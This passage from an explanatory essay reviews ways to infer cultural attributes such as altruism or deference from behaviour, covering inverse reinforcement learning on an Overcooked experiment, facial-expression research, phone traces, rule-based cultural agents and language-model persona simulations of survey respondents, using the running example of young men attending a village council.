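An attendance list shows which young men came to the council, regardless of what they might have told an interviewer about obeying their elders. Nobody has to translate a question or rate himself against his neighbours. But the list doesn't record the men's reasons, so a modeller who wants to forecast what they will do under a new elder has to infer those reasons from their actions.

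### Inferring rewards from actions

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer decides what to reward, such as points in a game, and a program finds by trial and error the behaviour that earns the most. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program observes behaviour and infers rewards that would make that behaviour sensible. The University of Washington gives the example of a tennis robot that, instead of being rewarded whenever it scores a point, watches professionals and infers that they are trying to score.

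The difficulty is that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Suppose a young man stays for every council, although he could earn $5 in town. Staying must be worth more than $5 to him, but he might value the elder's good opinion, want to avoid a fine for absence, or enjoy seeing his friends. Each row below is a set of rewards, in dollars, that fits everything he has done so far:

| Respect for the elder | Avoiding the fine | Seeing friends | If the elder abolishes the fine | If his friends move away |
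|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | Stays | Stays |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | Goes to town | Stays |
| 0 | 0 | 6 | Stays | Goes to town |

Any mixture that adds up to more than $5 fits equally well. So does a reward of zero for everything, wages included, because then no choice is better than any other. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the problem "ill-posed" for this reason.

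More data help only if the circumstances vary in the right way. If the young man leaves when the wage rises to $8, the modeller learns that staying is worth between $5 and $8 to him, but not why. To tell whether he stays out of respect or fear of the fine, she has to see what he does when there is no fine.

Real people are also inconsistent, so many versions of the method assume only that people choose better options more often. In a common version, the odds of choosing one option over another are *e* raised to the difference in their rewards. If the young man stays for seven councils out of ten, his odds of staying are 7 to 3, and staying is worth ln(7/3), or about 0.85 units, more than going. This estimate depends on the assumption about how people make mistakes, and it still doesn't separate his motives.

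Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tried to learn how much weight simulated agents gave to each of several values. One of their tests involved choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's. Correlations between the values made the weights harder to learn. If the quickest road is usually also the cheapest, for example, it is hard to tell from a driver's choices whether he cares more about time or money. Such correlations are common in village life, where the elder whom people respect may also be the one who can fine them.

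### Learning altruism from a cooking game

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) applied inverse reinforcement learning to data from two cultural groups in the United States, 190 adults who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. Earlier research had described Latinos as more collectivist, so the team expected the Latino participants to help others more.

The participants played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks work in adjoining kitchens, and each earns 10 points for every onion soup delivered within 60 seconds. The cook on the left has onions close to the stove, while the cook on the right must walk much further for them. The left cook can put an onion on a shared counter for the other to use, but this leaves less time to make their own soup.

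In Round 1, each participant played on the left. Participants did not know that a program controlled the other cook, which signalled for help whenever it walked past the counter empty-handed. Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered (standard deviation 0.28), and White participants shared 0.14 (standard deviation 0.21).

The combined standard deviation is about 0.24, so the gap of 0.10 is about 0.4 standard deviations. If sharing followed bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen Latino participant would share more than a randomly chosen White one about 62 per cent of the time. Given equal numbers from each group, someone guessing a player's group from their sharing would be right about 58 per cent of the time. The real distributions can't be bell curves, because nobody can share fewer than zero onions and both standard deviations are larger than the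 averages. Many players in both groups probably shared nothing.

The gap is also small in practice, amounting to less than half an onion for a player who delivers four soups. The measure partly reflects skill, because it divides onions shared by soups delivered. A player who shares one onion scores 0.5 if they deliver two soups but 0.25 if they deliver four.

Gender may account for some of the gap. Women made up 78 per cent of the White participants but 52 per cent of the Latino ones, and men shared more. Oliveira and colleagues describe the effect of gender as double that of cultural group. If that means men shared 0.2 more onions per soup, the difference in gender mix alone would produce a gap of 0.26 × 0.2, or about 0.05, half the gap they found. They report that Latino participants still shared significantly more after controlling for gender, age and politics. However, they trained their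 AI agents on each group's unadjusted play, so the "Latino" agent learned partly from a group with a higher proportion of men.

For training, the team extracted 2,958 short sequences from Round 1, each running from the moment a player picked up an onion to the moment the player put it down. In 476 of them (16 per cent), the onion went to the other cook. The method then worked in a loop:

1. A small neural network takes 18 numbers that describe a moment in the game, such as the cook's position relative to the stove and whether there is an onion on the shared counter, and assigns that moment a reward.
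2. A reinforcement learning program finds a way of playing that earns as much of this reward as possible.
3. The training program compares how often this play reaches each situation with how often the human players reached it.
4. It raises the reward for situations that people reached more often than the agent did, lowers it for those they reached less often, and returns to step 2.

The team trained one agent on each group's play, and two more, one on only the sequences with sharing and one on only those without. The agents trained on the two groups both placed a high value on onions in their own pot. The Latino-trained agent valued an onion on the shared counter, and the other cook holding an onion, more than the White-trained agent did. It also valued sharing more, relative to cooking, in six new kitchen layouts, some of which made helping easier and some harder.

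Unlike simply copying the players, learning these rewards lets a critic inspect them and lets the agent apply them to a new task. To test the rewards on a new task, Oliveira and colleagues created a game about money. The agent starts with 5 units and a poorer agent starts with 2. Each loses 1 or 2 units at every step. The first agent's occasional salary roughly covers its expenses, but the poorer agent's salary falls far short. At each of 100 steps, the first agent either keeps its money or donates one unit.

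The researchers carried over two rewards from the cooking game. "Onions in pot" became "I have the resource", worth 1 to every agent. "Other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource", worth 0.27 to the Latino-trained agent and 0.08 to the White-trained one. They also added a penalty for running out of money. Over 100 games, the Latino-trained agent donated more often.

This result follows almost directly from the numbers the researchers carried over, because an agent that puts more value on someone else having money has more reason to give it away. The uncertain step is their manual decision to treat a stranger having an onion as equivalent to a stranger having money. No people played the donation game, so nobody knows whether the Latino participants would have donated more. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge this and say that if people's choices did not match the agents', the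 AI would be culturally misaligned.

They list other limits too. They studied two groups and one behaviour, chose the 18 inputs specifically for this game, and did not ask players what they believed or intended. They paid participants for taking part, not for points, so helping cost nobody any money. They also warn that an agent that learns from a community can learn its prejudices. Rajesh Rao, the senior author, told the University of Washington that the approach should scale with more data, and that a company could use it to teach a model a culture's values before deploying it there. The experiment shows reasonably well that the method can recover a difference between two groups in a simple game, but it gives little support for Rao's broader expectations.

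### How much of the attribute is the situation

In Round 2, the participants moved to the harder kitchen. The program in the easier kitchen left onions on the counter for a random half of them and never helped the rest. Everyone then returned to the easier kitchen for Round 3. Players who had received help shared roughly twice as many onions per soup as in Round 1, while the others' sharing hardly changed.

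Oliveira and colleagues put the change between Rounds 1 and 3 at 0.28 standard deviations, about two-thirds of the gap between the groups. In onions per soup, the change looks larger than the gap. All players together averaged about 0.18 in Round 1, so doubling that adds another 0.18, compared with a gap of 0.10 between the groups. The two comparisons can give different results if, for example, players differed from one another much more in Round 3.

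On either measure, one minute of help from a stranger had an effect roughly comparable in size to that of cultural background. The evidence for help's effect is also stronger, because the researchers assigned help at random, whereas the cultural groups differed in gender, politics and no doubt much else. If help doubled sharing in both groups, White players who had received it would average 0.28, more than the Latino players' 0.24 in Round 1. The gap between the groups was statistically significant only in Round 1.

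Some of the difference must still come from the players themselves, because one group shared more in Round 1 even though everybody had the same kitchen and the same partner. But a rule such as "shares a little at first, and about twice as much after receiving help" would describe these players better than "altruism = 0.24". The trained agents can't follow such a rule, because none of their 18 inputs records whether the other cook has ever helped them.

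People's behaviour also depends on how they understand the situation. Oliveira and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Lee Cronk of the trust game, in which one player sends money to another, who may return some of it. Maasai men in East Africa played differently when the researcher described the game in terms of a local tradition of gift-giving. A reward function learned from one version of the game could therefore be inaccurate for the other, even for the same men.

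The modeller should record who came to each council meeting, the wage in town that day, whether the elder was fining absentees, and whether he had recently lent anyone seed. If a man attends only after a loan, a fixed deference value of 0.6 will predict his behaviour badly in a year when the elder has nothing to lend.

### What a face reveals

Smiles and scowls are also behaviour, and cameras can record millions of them. If a program could infer feelings from faces, a modeller could find out whether the young men fear the elder or like him, which she can't tell from attendance alone.

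*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence for the common belief that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a characteristic expression. It cites a pooled analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which people made the expected face in only 19 per cent of emotional episodes on average. That was more often than chance, but it means an angry person usually doesn't scowl.

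People also scowl when they aren't angry. Most studies do not report how often, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a camera records a man at 1,000 moments and he is angry in 100 of them. He scowls in 19 of the angry moments. He also scowls in 45 of the other 900, or 5 per cent, because he is concentrating or facing the sun. A program that treated every scowl as anger would be wrong about 45 of his 64 scowls, or 70 per cent.

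Researchers have no objective test for anger, so they rely on what participants report or assume that a certain film will make people angry. If some participants felt no anger, the figure of 19 per cent understates the link between feelings and faces.

The belief in six universal expressions rests largely on studies that showed people photographs of posed faces and asked them to choose a word from a short list. Of 87 studies in a 2002 analysis, 83 used such lists. Agreement was high, but people who had to label a scowl as happy, afraid, surprised, angry, sad or disgusted couldn't answer "puzzled" or "determined", which people do choose when researchers offer them.

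Agreement falls when people describe faces in their own words. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, 44 per cent described the smiling face as happy and 65 per cent the scowling one as angry, but they often used "angry" for other faces too. Trobriand Islanders in the South Pacific saw the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western researchers label as fear as threatening. Some people described an action instead of a feeling. In early fieldwork in the South Pacific, researchers who received answers such as "she is just looking" asked for an emotion word, which removed answers that might have counted against their theory.

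A much larger study seems to contradict the review. *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) describes an analysis of six million public videos from 144 countries. Cowen, Prasad and their colleagues trained one neural network to label facial expressions and others to identify the occasion, such as a wedding or a sporting event. They then calculated how often each of 16 expressions went with each occasion in 12 world regions. Faces labelled "awe" were more common in videos of fireworks, and faces labelled "triumph" in videos of sport. About 70 per cent of these associations were shared across regions, and neighbouring regions were generally more alike than distant ones.

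Regions can share an association even if it is weak. If "awe" faces appeared in 4 per cent of fireworks videos and 2 per cent of other videos in every region, the regions would agree perfectly, although 96 per cent of fireworks videos would contain no such face. Similarly, if people everywhere scowled in 19 per cent of their angry moments, the scowl would be universal but still a poor guide to anger. Barrett and colleagues and Cowen's team can both be right, because Barrett and colleagues asked whether a face reveals what one person feels, while Cowen's team asked whether similar faces appear on similar occasions around the world.

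English-speaking raters in India labelled the clips in the video study by choosing from a list of emotion words, according to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*. They gave 273,599 ratings to 186,744 clips, about one and a half per clip. Barrett objected that all the raters came from one culture and that the list offered words such as "anger" instead of descriptions such as "scowl".

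Her objection weakens the claim that the people in the videos are expressing awe. It has less effect on the finding that faces labelled "awe" are more common at fireworks, which would still hold if the researchers renamed the label "wide eyes and open mouth". The raters also determined which movements the network groups as one expression. If Peruvians distinguish two kinds of smile that raters in India do not, the network will count them as the same smile, and Peru will look more like other places than it is.

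Cowen told Scientific American that his team does not claim to infer what anyone feels. His co-author Dacher Keltner went further, saying in an article by Anwar for the University of California that the study supports Darwin's theory that expressing emotion in our faces is universal. The data fit Cowen's description better, because the team had no information about what the people in the videos felt.

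Later work by some of the same researchers addressed the problem of having raters from a single culture. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024), 5,833 people in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela photographed themselves imitating 4,659 facial expressions. They rated what each expression meant using 48 terms in their country's version of the survey, which came in four languages. A network learned to predict each country's ratings separately, without being told which words were translations of each other.

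The researchers found 28 kinds of expression with a consistent meaning in at least one country, and 21 of these had much the same meaning in all six. Overall, 63 per cent of the variation in meaning was shared. The rest could come from culture, imperfect translation or sampling error. One expression that people in three countries associated with awkwardness meant determination in Ethiopia and craving in Venezuela.

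This is better evidence of shared meaning than the video study, because people in each country supplied their own ratings. But they still had to choose from a list, and they all had a computer and a webcam, so the sample excludes people like the Hadza. The study also measured what others see in a person's face, not what that person feels.

*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* compares facial expressions with reported feelings in 45,231 recordings of people watching short videos, largely in North America, Europe and Japan. Their reports contained 21 distinct dimensions of emotion, and their faces predicted at least 12 of them, although individuals differed greatly. Faces therefore carry information about feelings, especially when averaged over many people, but a modeller can't rely on one person's expression on one occasion.

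Context supplies much of the information about emotion that facial expressions lack. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors responded to detailed scenarios, and their expressions were moderately consistent only for fear, happiness and surprise. People rated photographs of the actors differently when they also saw the scenario. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Tracy and other psychologists who replied to Barrett's review agreed that expressions do not match six emotions one to one. They proposed measuring voice, posture and head movements as well as faces.

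*Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues, 2026), the most recent review, covers 21 studies and concludes that the facial expressions people make are largely universal, with some cultural differences. In one early experiment, Japanese and American students watched stress-inducing films. The two groups made a similar range of expressions, but when a high-status experimenter was in the room, the Japanese students smiled to hide their feelings and the Americans did not.

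The smile in that experiment is good evidence of a norm about how to behave in front of a superior, though poor evidence of happiness. Someone modelling respect for elders could use such evidence by comparing the same young man's face when the elder is present and when the elder is absent, without having to decide what the young man feels.

### Phone and online traces

Phones and websites record people's calls, locations, purchases, searches and posts. The main advantage of these records for a modeller is that they cover the same person many times. Location records could show whether the same man attended each of 50 councils. Combined with the wage and the weather on each day, they could give her the variation she needs to separate one motive from another.

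Records of behaviour rarely show what an action meant. Twelve calls to an elder in a week might reflect respect, a debt or a quarrel over land. Online behaviour also depends on the website, because people can react only to what it shows them, using the buttons it provides.

People also choose what to make public. Cowen and Prasad used videos uploaded from mobile phones for one of their two analyses because these were more likely to contain natural expressions. But people who post a wedding video may never post a quarrel with their father, so even six million videos can leave out the occasions that matter most for a model of deference.

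The people who leave no traces may also behave differently from those who do. Suppose that 60 of the village's 100 young men carry phones, and that half of them attend the council, compared with 80 per cent of the 40 without phones. In total, 30 men with phones and 32 without attend, so real attendance is 62 per cent, but the phone records show 50 per cent. Collecting more months of data will not correct this error, because the same 40 men are missing every time. Shared phones cause a different error, since the man carrying a phone at the council may be its owner's brother. The modeller can estimate both errors by having somebody write down who attends a few council meetings and comparing those lists with the phone records.

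## Putting the attributes into a model

After deriving an attribute, the modeller has to connect it to the decisions of her simulated young men. She can write the connection herself as a number or a rule, or she can describe each young man to a language model and use its answer as his decision. She can also train the language model further until its answers match the villagers'.

### Weights and rules

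In the Culturally Affected Behavior project at the University of Southern California, van Lent and colleagues gave simulated characters a list of norms such as "avoids-alcohol" and "is-not-corrupt". Each norm has a weight that depends on the culture and a degree that reflects how far the current situation supports or challenges the norm. The program multiplies each weight by its degree and adds the results to get the character's comfort with the situation. Every character has the same list, and a norm with a weight of zero has no effect.

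The project's examples are Farid, an Iraqi police officer, and Fritz, a German one. Suppose a trainee brings each of them a gift (the numbers are invented):

| Norm | Farid's weight | Fritz's weight | Degree for whisky | Degree for sweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observes Islam | 0.9 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Avoids alcohol | 0.8 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Is not corrupt | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

A gift of whisky lowers Farid's comfort by 1.37 (0.45 + 0.80 + 0.12) and Fritz's by 0.54. Sweets lower Farid's comfort by only 0.12, but they lower Fritz's by the same 0.54 because he suspects a bribe whatever the gift is.

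To replace Farid with Fritz, an author changes the weights and the character's appearance, movements and voice, and leaves the rest of the program alone. This works only if cultural knowledge can be separated from knowledge of the task, as the team hypothesized. The two were hard to separate in the team's own training game about negotiating with Iraqis. Its developers had scattered Iraqi culture throughout the program, some of it implicitly, so moving the game to another country would have meant rewriting much of it.

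Authors can't calculate the weights from Hofstede's country scores. Van Lent and colleagues point out that authors can't learn from any score that a woman in a Muslim culture should not be the one to offer a man her hand. At most, a high masculinity score is a reason to look into how men and women greet each other. The team planned to judge the system by whether characters were believable, whether the program ran without crashing, how quickly authors could add a culture, and whether the program could explain a character's behaviour. None of these criteria involves comparing Farid with real Iraqi police officers.

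Hand-set weights therefore make it easy to build a stereotype. In the table above, Farid's low weight for "is not corrupt" makes the contrast with Fritz clearer, but no evidence supports that weight. A trainee who practised with this Farid would come to believe that Iraqi officers care little about corruption.

### How one Hofstede score changes one decision

*Agent-Based Modeling of Culture's Consequences for Trade* (Verwaart, 2011) uses formulas to connect Hofstede's scores to the decisions of simulated traders, who haggle over the price and quality of goods. One of the traders' settings is impatience, the probability that a trader walks out when a bid is far too low or the other side has stopped making progress. It is normally 0.3 but can range from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on culture.

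The program first rescales each country's scores to run from 0 to 1. It takes the larger of uncertainty avoidance and masculinity as the pressure towards impatience. The pressure towards patience is the largest of several other quantities, including long-term orientation and one minus masculinity. It subtracts the second pressure from the first, and a positive result moves impatience that fraction of the way from 0.3 to 0.7. For a trader who is dealing with a stranger of equal rank, and whose other scores are all 0.5:

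| Uncertainty avoidance | Towards impatience | Towards patience | Difference | Chance of walking out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.46 |

After three such disappointments, the low-scoring trader is still negotiating 34 per cent of the time (0.7³), and the high-scoring trader 16 per cent (0.54³).

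Raising the uncertainty avoidance score from 0.1 to 0.5 changes nothing, because masculinity already sets the pressure at 0.5. In a country with a masculinity of 0.9, uncertainty avoidance would affect impatience only if it was above 0.9. Verwaart used the largest value instead of an average so that one dimension could have a strong effect without high scores on the others. This is a sensible programming choice, but he didn't base it on observations of traders.

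The link between uncertainty avoidance and impatience comes from expert opinion. Verwaart took it from descriptions he had published with Gert Jan Hofstede, a co-author of Geert Hofstede's later books, in which uncertainty-avoiding traders think that time is money and want to go straight to their target. Verwaart acknowledges that he had no evidence for the shape of his formulas or the size of their effects.

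Test runs with the simulated traders fully confirmed eight of nine predictions. But the predictions came from the same descriptions as the formulas, so the runs show only that the program works as intended, as Verwaart acknowledges. He also compared the model with research in which Japanese and American negotiators achieved less with each other than with their compatriots. The match depended on another number he had to choose, the social distance that traders feel from one another. With distance at its maximum for everybody, Japanese pairs made nine deals per run, fewer than the 19 between Japanese sellers and American buyers. When he halved the distance between Japanese traders, they made 43. Japanese traders plausibly feel closer to one another than to Americans, but the result depends as much on that assumption as on Hofstede's scores.

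Every trader from a country gets the same scores, so this method builds in the ecological fallacy unless the modeller adds variation between individuals. One way to do this is to base the simulated people on real ones. In *Sociocultural Modeling in the Social Identity Look-Ahead Simulation*, Bos, Greenberg and colleagues (2011) created 3,300 simulated Nigerians from respondents to a 2001 opinion survey, so ethnicity, religion and party are correlated in the simulation as they were among the respondents. When two groups come into conflict, the program spreads goodwill and hostility to other groups according to how many members the groups share.

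Using data from real respondents did not make up for guesswork in the rules. The team called the design of the spreading mechanism "more craft than science". In a simulated election, they hid each person's party and had the program infer it from the person's other ties. The program was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an ordinary regression. Its score is probably inflated, because the team had built the links between groups from the same respondents.

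Their Nigerian data also show why a fixed weight can mislead. The share of people who named ethnicity as their strongest identity fell between the 2000 and 2001 surveys and rose again by 2003. A political scientist who advised the team suggested that the 1999 and 2003 elections had made ethnic loyalties more prominent. If so, a weight measured in 2001 would be too low for the next election, when a modeller would most want to use it.

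### Simulated survey samples

With persona prompting, the modeller doesn't have to write a formula. The modeller could describe each of the village's young men to a language model by age, schooling, marital status and work, then ask how strongly that man would agree that the young should obey their elders. Argyle and colleagues introduced this idea in 2023 as "silicon sampling". They gave GPT-3 detailed backstories based on real survey respondents and had it answer in the respondents' place, according to *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026).

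According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), Argyle and colleagues reproduced overall patterns in American political surveys with simulated answers, but Bisbee and colleagues then found that such answers can misrepresent the variation within a population and its subgroups. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes how simulated samples can match human averages but vary too little and give different regression estimates.

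In this invented example, 100 young men and their 100 simulated counterparts rate their agreement from 1 to 5:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real men | 15 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 25 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Simulated men | 0 | 0 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 3.3 | 0.5 |

The simulated men's average answer exactly matches the real men's. But if the men who answer 1 or 2 are the ones who would ignore a summons to the council, then 30 of the real men would stay away and none of the simulated men would.

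When a simulation understates the variation within groups, it also exaggerates the differences between them. Suppose landowners' sons average 3.6 on obedience and labourers' sons 3.0, with a standard deviation of 1.2 in each group. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen landowner's son is more obedient than a randomly chosen labourer's son 64 per cent of the time. If the simulation has both averages right but a standard deviation of only 0.4, the figure is 86 per cent. The simulation then stereotypes both groups by turning a modest tendency into something close to a rule.

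Correlations between attributes and answers come out too strong for a related reason. The personas differ only in their descriptions, so if a model gives nearly the same answer each time it is given the same description, schooling or land appears to explain almost all the variation in answers. Among real people, most of that variation comes from things that no short description includes, such as a family quarrel.

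Later models' answers still varied less than people's. *LLM Survey Simulation, Synthetic Panels, and AI Across the Survey Lifecycle* (2026) summarises a 2026 working paper in which Dalloul and Pfeifer compared five models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, with three economic surveys. The models' average inflation forecast was within a percentage point of the human average. However, between 44 and 70 per cent of people gave answers more than three points away from the most common one, while almost none of the simulated respondents did.

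Simulated samples do worst on socially sensitive topics, where models shift towards respectable answers. This matters for cultural attributes because questions about women, religion and parents are often sensitive. Simulated samples may also miss change over time. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared simulated answers with several years of surveys of cybersecurity professionals and found that the simulated answers changed little from year to year.

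The method is better at predicting changes in the average. *Probable but Not Valid* notes that simulations have predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters. A modeller might therefore learn from a simulation whether mentioning a fine is likely to raise support for the council, even if she can't learn how many men oppose the council.

### Egyptians and Americans

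AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested personas against the individuals they described. They took 303 Egyptians and 303 Americans from the World Values Survey and paired them by sex, age, social class, education and marital status. Four language models then answered 30 survey questions as each person, in English and in Arabic. The researchers left out cases where both members of a pair had given the same answer, which makes the test harder but focuses it on what differs between the countries. This is the percentage of answers that matched the real person's exactly:

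| Model | Egyptians, in English | Egyptians, in Arabic | Americans, in English | Americans, in Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 23 | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 26 | 23 | 37 | 36 |
| AceGPT-Chat | 29 | 31 | 30 | 25 |
| mT0-XXL | 29 | 27 | 28 | 35 |

On average, the models matched 34 per cent of the Americans' answers and 27 per cent of the Egyptians'. Asking in Arabic improved GPT-3.5's and AceGPT's scores for Egyptians but not those of the other two models. AceGPT is LLaMA-2 with further training on Arabic and English text. That training raised its score for Egyptians in Arabic from 23 to 31 but lowered its score for Americans in English from 37 to 30.

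The researchers also used a score that gives partial credit for near misses. On this score, the models represented men better than women, older people better than younger ones, and richer and better-educated people better than poorer and less educated ones. When the researchers instructed GPT-3.5 to reason like an anthropologist about each respondent's circumstances, its exact matches for Egyptians rose from 24 to 28 per cent and the scores became more even across classes.

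Two Egyptians with identical descriptions often disagree, so a perfect score was impossible. The study doesn't estimate the highest score the descriptions would allow, so the gap between the countries is more informative than either figure alone. The procedure also kept only the most common of five answers to each question, which discards some of the variation in the models' answers. All four models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

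### Guessing the country from the behaviour

A model might have learned how groups differ and still role-play them badly. In *To Generate or Discriminate?*, Pandey, Saha and Choudhury (2025) separated the knowledge from the role-play by reversing the task. They used a dataset in which 50 readers from India, Mexico and the United States had marked the passages they didn't understand in 57 English-language book reviews. A model saw only the marked passages and had to rank the three countries by how likely the readers were to come from each.

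The researchers also had models role-play the readers and mark the same reviews. They expected models to identify a country more easily from these simulated marks, reasoning that models have learned stereotypes and would recognise their own. This was mostly true of three small models. But when GPT-4o judged one review at a time, it identified countries better from real readers' marks than from simulated ones, including its own. It had evidently learned something about the groups that it did not use when role-playing them.

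But when the models saw everything that one reader had marked across all the reviews, their guesses were close to chance. When the models role-played readers, every model marked "FDA", the American drug regulator, as a phrase the reader would not understand, even for readers whose history suggested they knew American culture well. These results suggest that a persona can carry information about a country but very little about the person, though they come from one small dataset about one kind of behaviour, and the models are all from 2024.

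### Pacifists and sociopaths in a wargame

Short personas can also fail to change a model's behaviour. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 107 national security experts play out a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, then had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulate teams of six players in the same game. Changing the mix of ages, genders and professional backgrounds among the simulated players made no significant difference to any of the 21 possible actions. Neither model's choices changed significantly when the researchers described every player on a team as a "strict pacifist" or, in other games, as an "aggressive sociopath".

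The models did respond to other parts of the prompt. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the researchers added the president's priorities, which included protecting American lives. The models used the instructions about the task but, as far as the test could detect, not the descriptions of the people. The simulated discussions had the same flaw. Players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt emphasised discussion, which the researchers called "farcical harmony".

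One model wrote the lines for all six players, which may have made them less distinct, and using a separate model for each player might work better. Both models date from 2023, and the researchers expected more capable ones to write better discussions. Even so, the study suggests an easy test for the village modeller. Before she trusts personas that differ slightly in their respect for elders, she should check that "despises every elder" and "worships every elder" lead to different attendance.

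### Personas built from long interviews

If six labels give too little information about a person, adding more should help. In 2024, Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a language model use each transcript as the basis for a persona. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that these personas scored about 85 per cent at reproducing the interviewees' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, compared with about 70 per cent for personas built from demographic labels.

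The 85 per cent is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later. If someone gives the same answer 80 per cent of the time, a score of 85 per cent means that the persona matches 68 per cent of their answers (0.85 × 0.80). This scoring is fair, because a persona should not be expected to match people's answers more consistently than they do themselves, but the score is easy to mistake for 85 per cent agreement.

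*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) lists several later studies with less encouraging results. Peng and colleagues found in 2025 that personas of specific individuals, called "digital twins", were no more accurate when built from full profiles than from demographics alone, and that they varied too little. In 2026, Ahn and colleagues found that richer profiles mostly reproduced the average answer to each question instead of what set a respondent apart. Personas built from years of a person's public comments have done better.

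Bigger models have not clearly solved the problem either. The polling company Verasight reports in *Synthetic Sampling Report II* that moving to GPT-5 and adding more information about respondents did not reliably improve accuracy, and one estimate of attitudes to immigration was off by 11.3 percentage points. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, describes four further experiments. Simulated answers came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The pattern is still plausible, because training data contains many published polls about presidents and few about new topics or something as local as respect for elders in one village.

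*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) is more favourable to detailed personas. In a study of attitudes to retirement, it compared personas that had only demographic labels with personas that also had a person's answers to related survey questions. The personas with survey answers varied more on all four scales. They also reproduced a combined effect of three characteristics that the demographic personas missed. The results are probably mixed because extra information helps when it is relevant to the question. Twenty answers about a young man's relations with his father should help predict whether he attends the council, but a two-hour interview about his childhood may not.

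### Training on survey answers

Fine-tuning changes the model's internal numbers, so the attribute no longer depends on a description in the prompt. The most direct method is to train a model on survey questions and people's answers. Whether the model can reproduce the spread of answers depends on what it is trained to predict. If 60 per cent of villagers agree that a son must ask permission to leave and 40 per cent disagree, a model trained on the most common answer will learn to agree every time, while one trained to predict the share of people giving each answer can learn the 60/40 split. Suh and colleagues took the second approach in 2025, using a large collection of surveys.

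The evidence is mixed on whether fine-tuning imitates individuals better than other methods. *Who are you?* (2026) cites one project in which fine-tuning outperformed prompting. It also cites another in which fine-tuning captured a person's chat style better than methods that look up what the person has said, but captured their opinions less well.

### Training on simulated conversations

People learn much of their culture from dealing with others, not from surveys. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, tried to imitate this with a method called CLCA:

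1. GPT-4 adapts everyday scenes to a culture, for example by moving a conversation from a London bar to a teahouse in Suzhou. Each scene has two characters with private goals.
2. A large model, Llama 3.1 70B, plays both characters. Its instructions describe the culture using Hofstede's dimensions and the World Values Survey's cultural map.
3. GPT-4 rates the conversations, and the researchers discard the bad ones.
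4. A model writes down the intention behind each turn and whether it reflects a cultural expectation, such as humility towards somebody older.
5. Smaller models train on the conversations and on explaining the intentions.

The researchers tested the models on 44 World Values Survey questions about social values, using 1,000 personas for each of five countries: Britain, China, Germany, Japan and Mexico. Llama 3.1 8B had the best result, with its exact matches to individuals' answers rising from 32 to 40 per cent. Training the same model on mathematics problems raised them only to 33 per cent, so the content of the conversations mattered. Training on conversations without the intentions gave 35 per cent, and training on intentions alone gave no improvement.

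They also measured how far each model's mix of answers was from the real mix, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two are identical. For the same model, the divergence fell from 0.60 to 0.51. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, and with natural logarithms, a model would score 0.60 if 98 per cent of its answers went one way, and 0.51 if about 96 per cent did. Questions with more options would give different figures, but the comparison suggests that the model still lacked most of the missing variation. Five of the other six models improved by less, and the sixth, Qwen2.5 7B, got slightly worse. None of the models is newer than 2024.

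The test was not fully independent of the training, because the cultural map in the role-play instructions comes from the same survey programme as the test. The method can also produce stereotypes. A model told to play a Chinese researcher, and given a description of China's average values, will probably portray someone more typically Chinese than most Chinese people. The smaller models then learn from thousands of such characters. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the risk of caricature and suggest using real conversations, which they haven't yet tried.

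### Rewarding agreement with norms

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CultureRL*, skip the example conversations and reward a model for agreeing with a country's norms. They used nine countries, from Bangladesh and Iraq to Germany and the United States:

1. They kept 62 World Values Survey questions that concern values and on which the most common answers differ between countries.
2. They sorted the questions into eight topics, such as religion and gender roles.
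3. They turned each country's most common answer into a norm. One of Iraq's is that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents.
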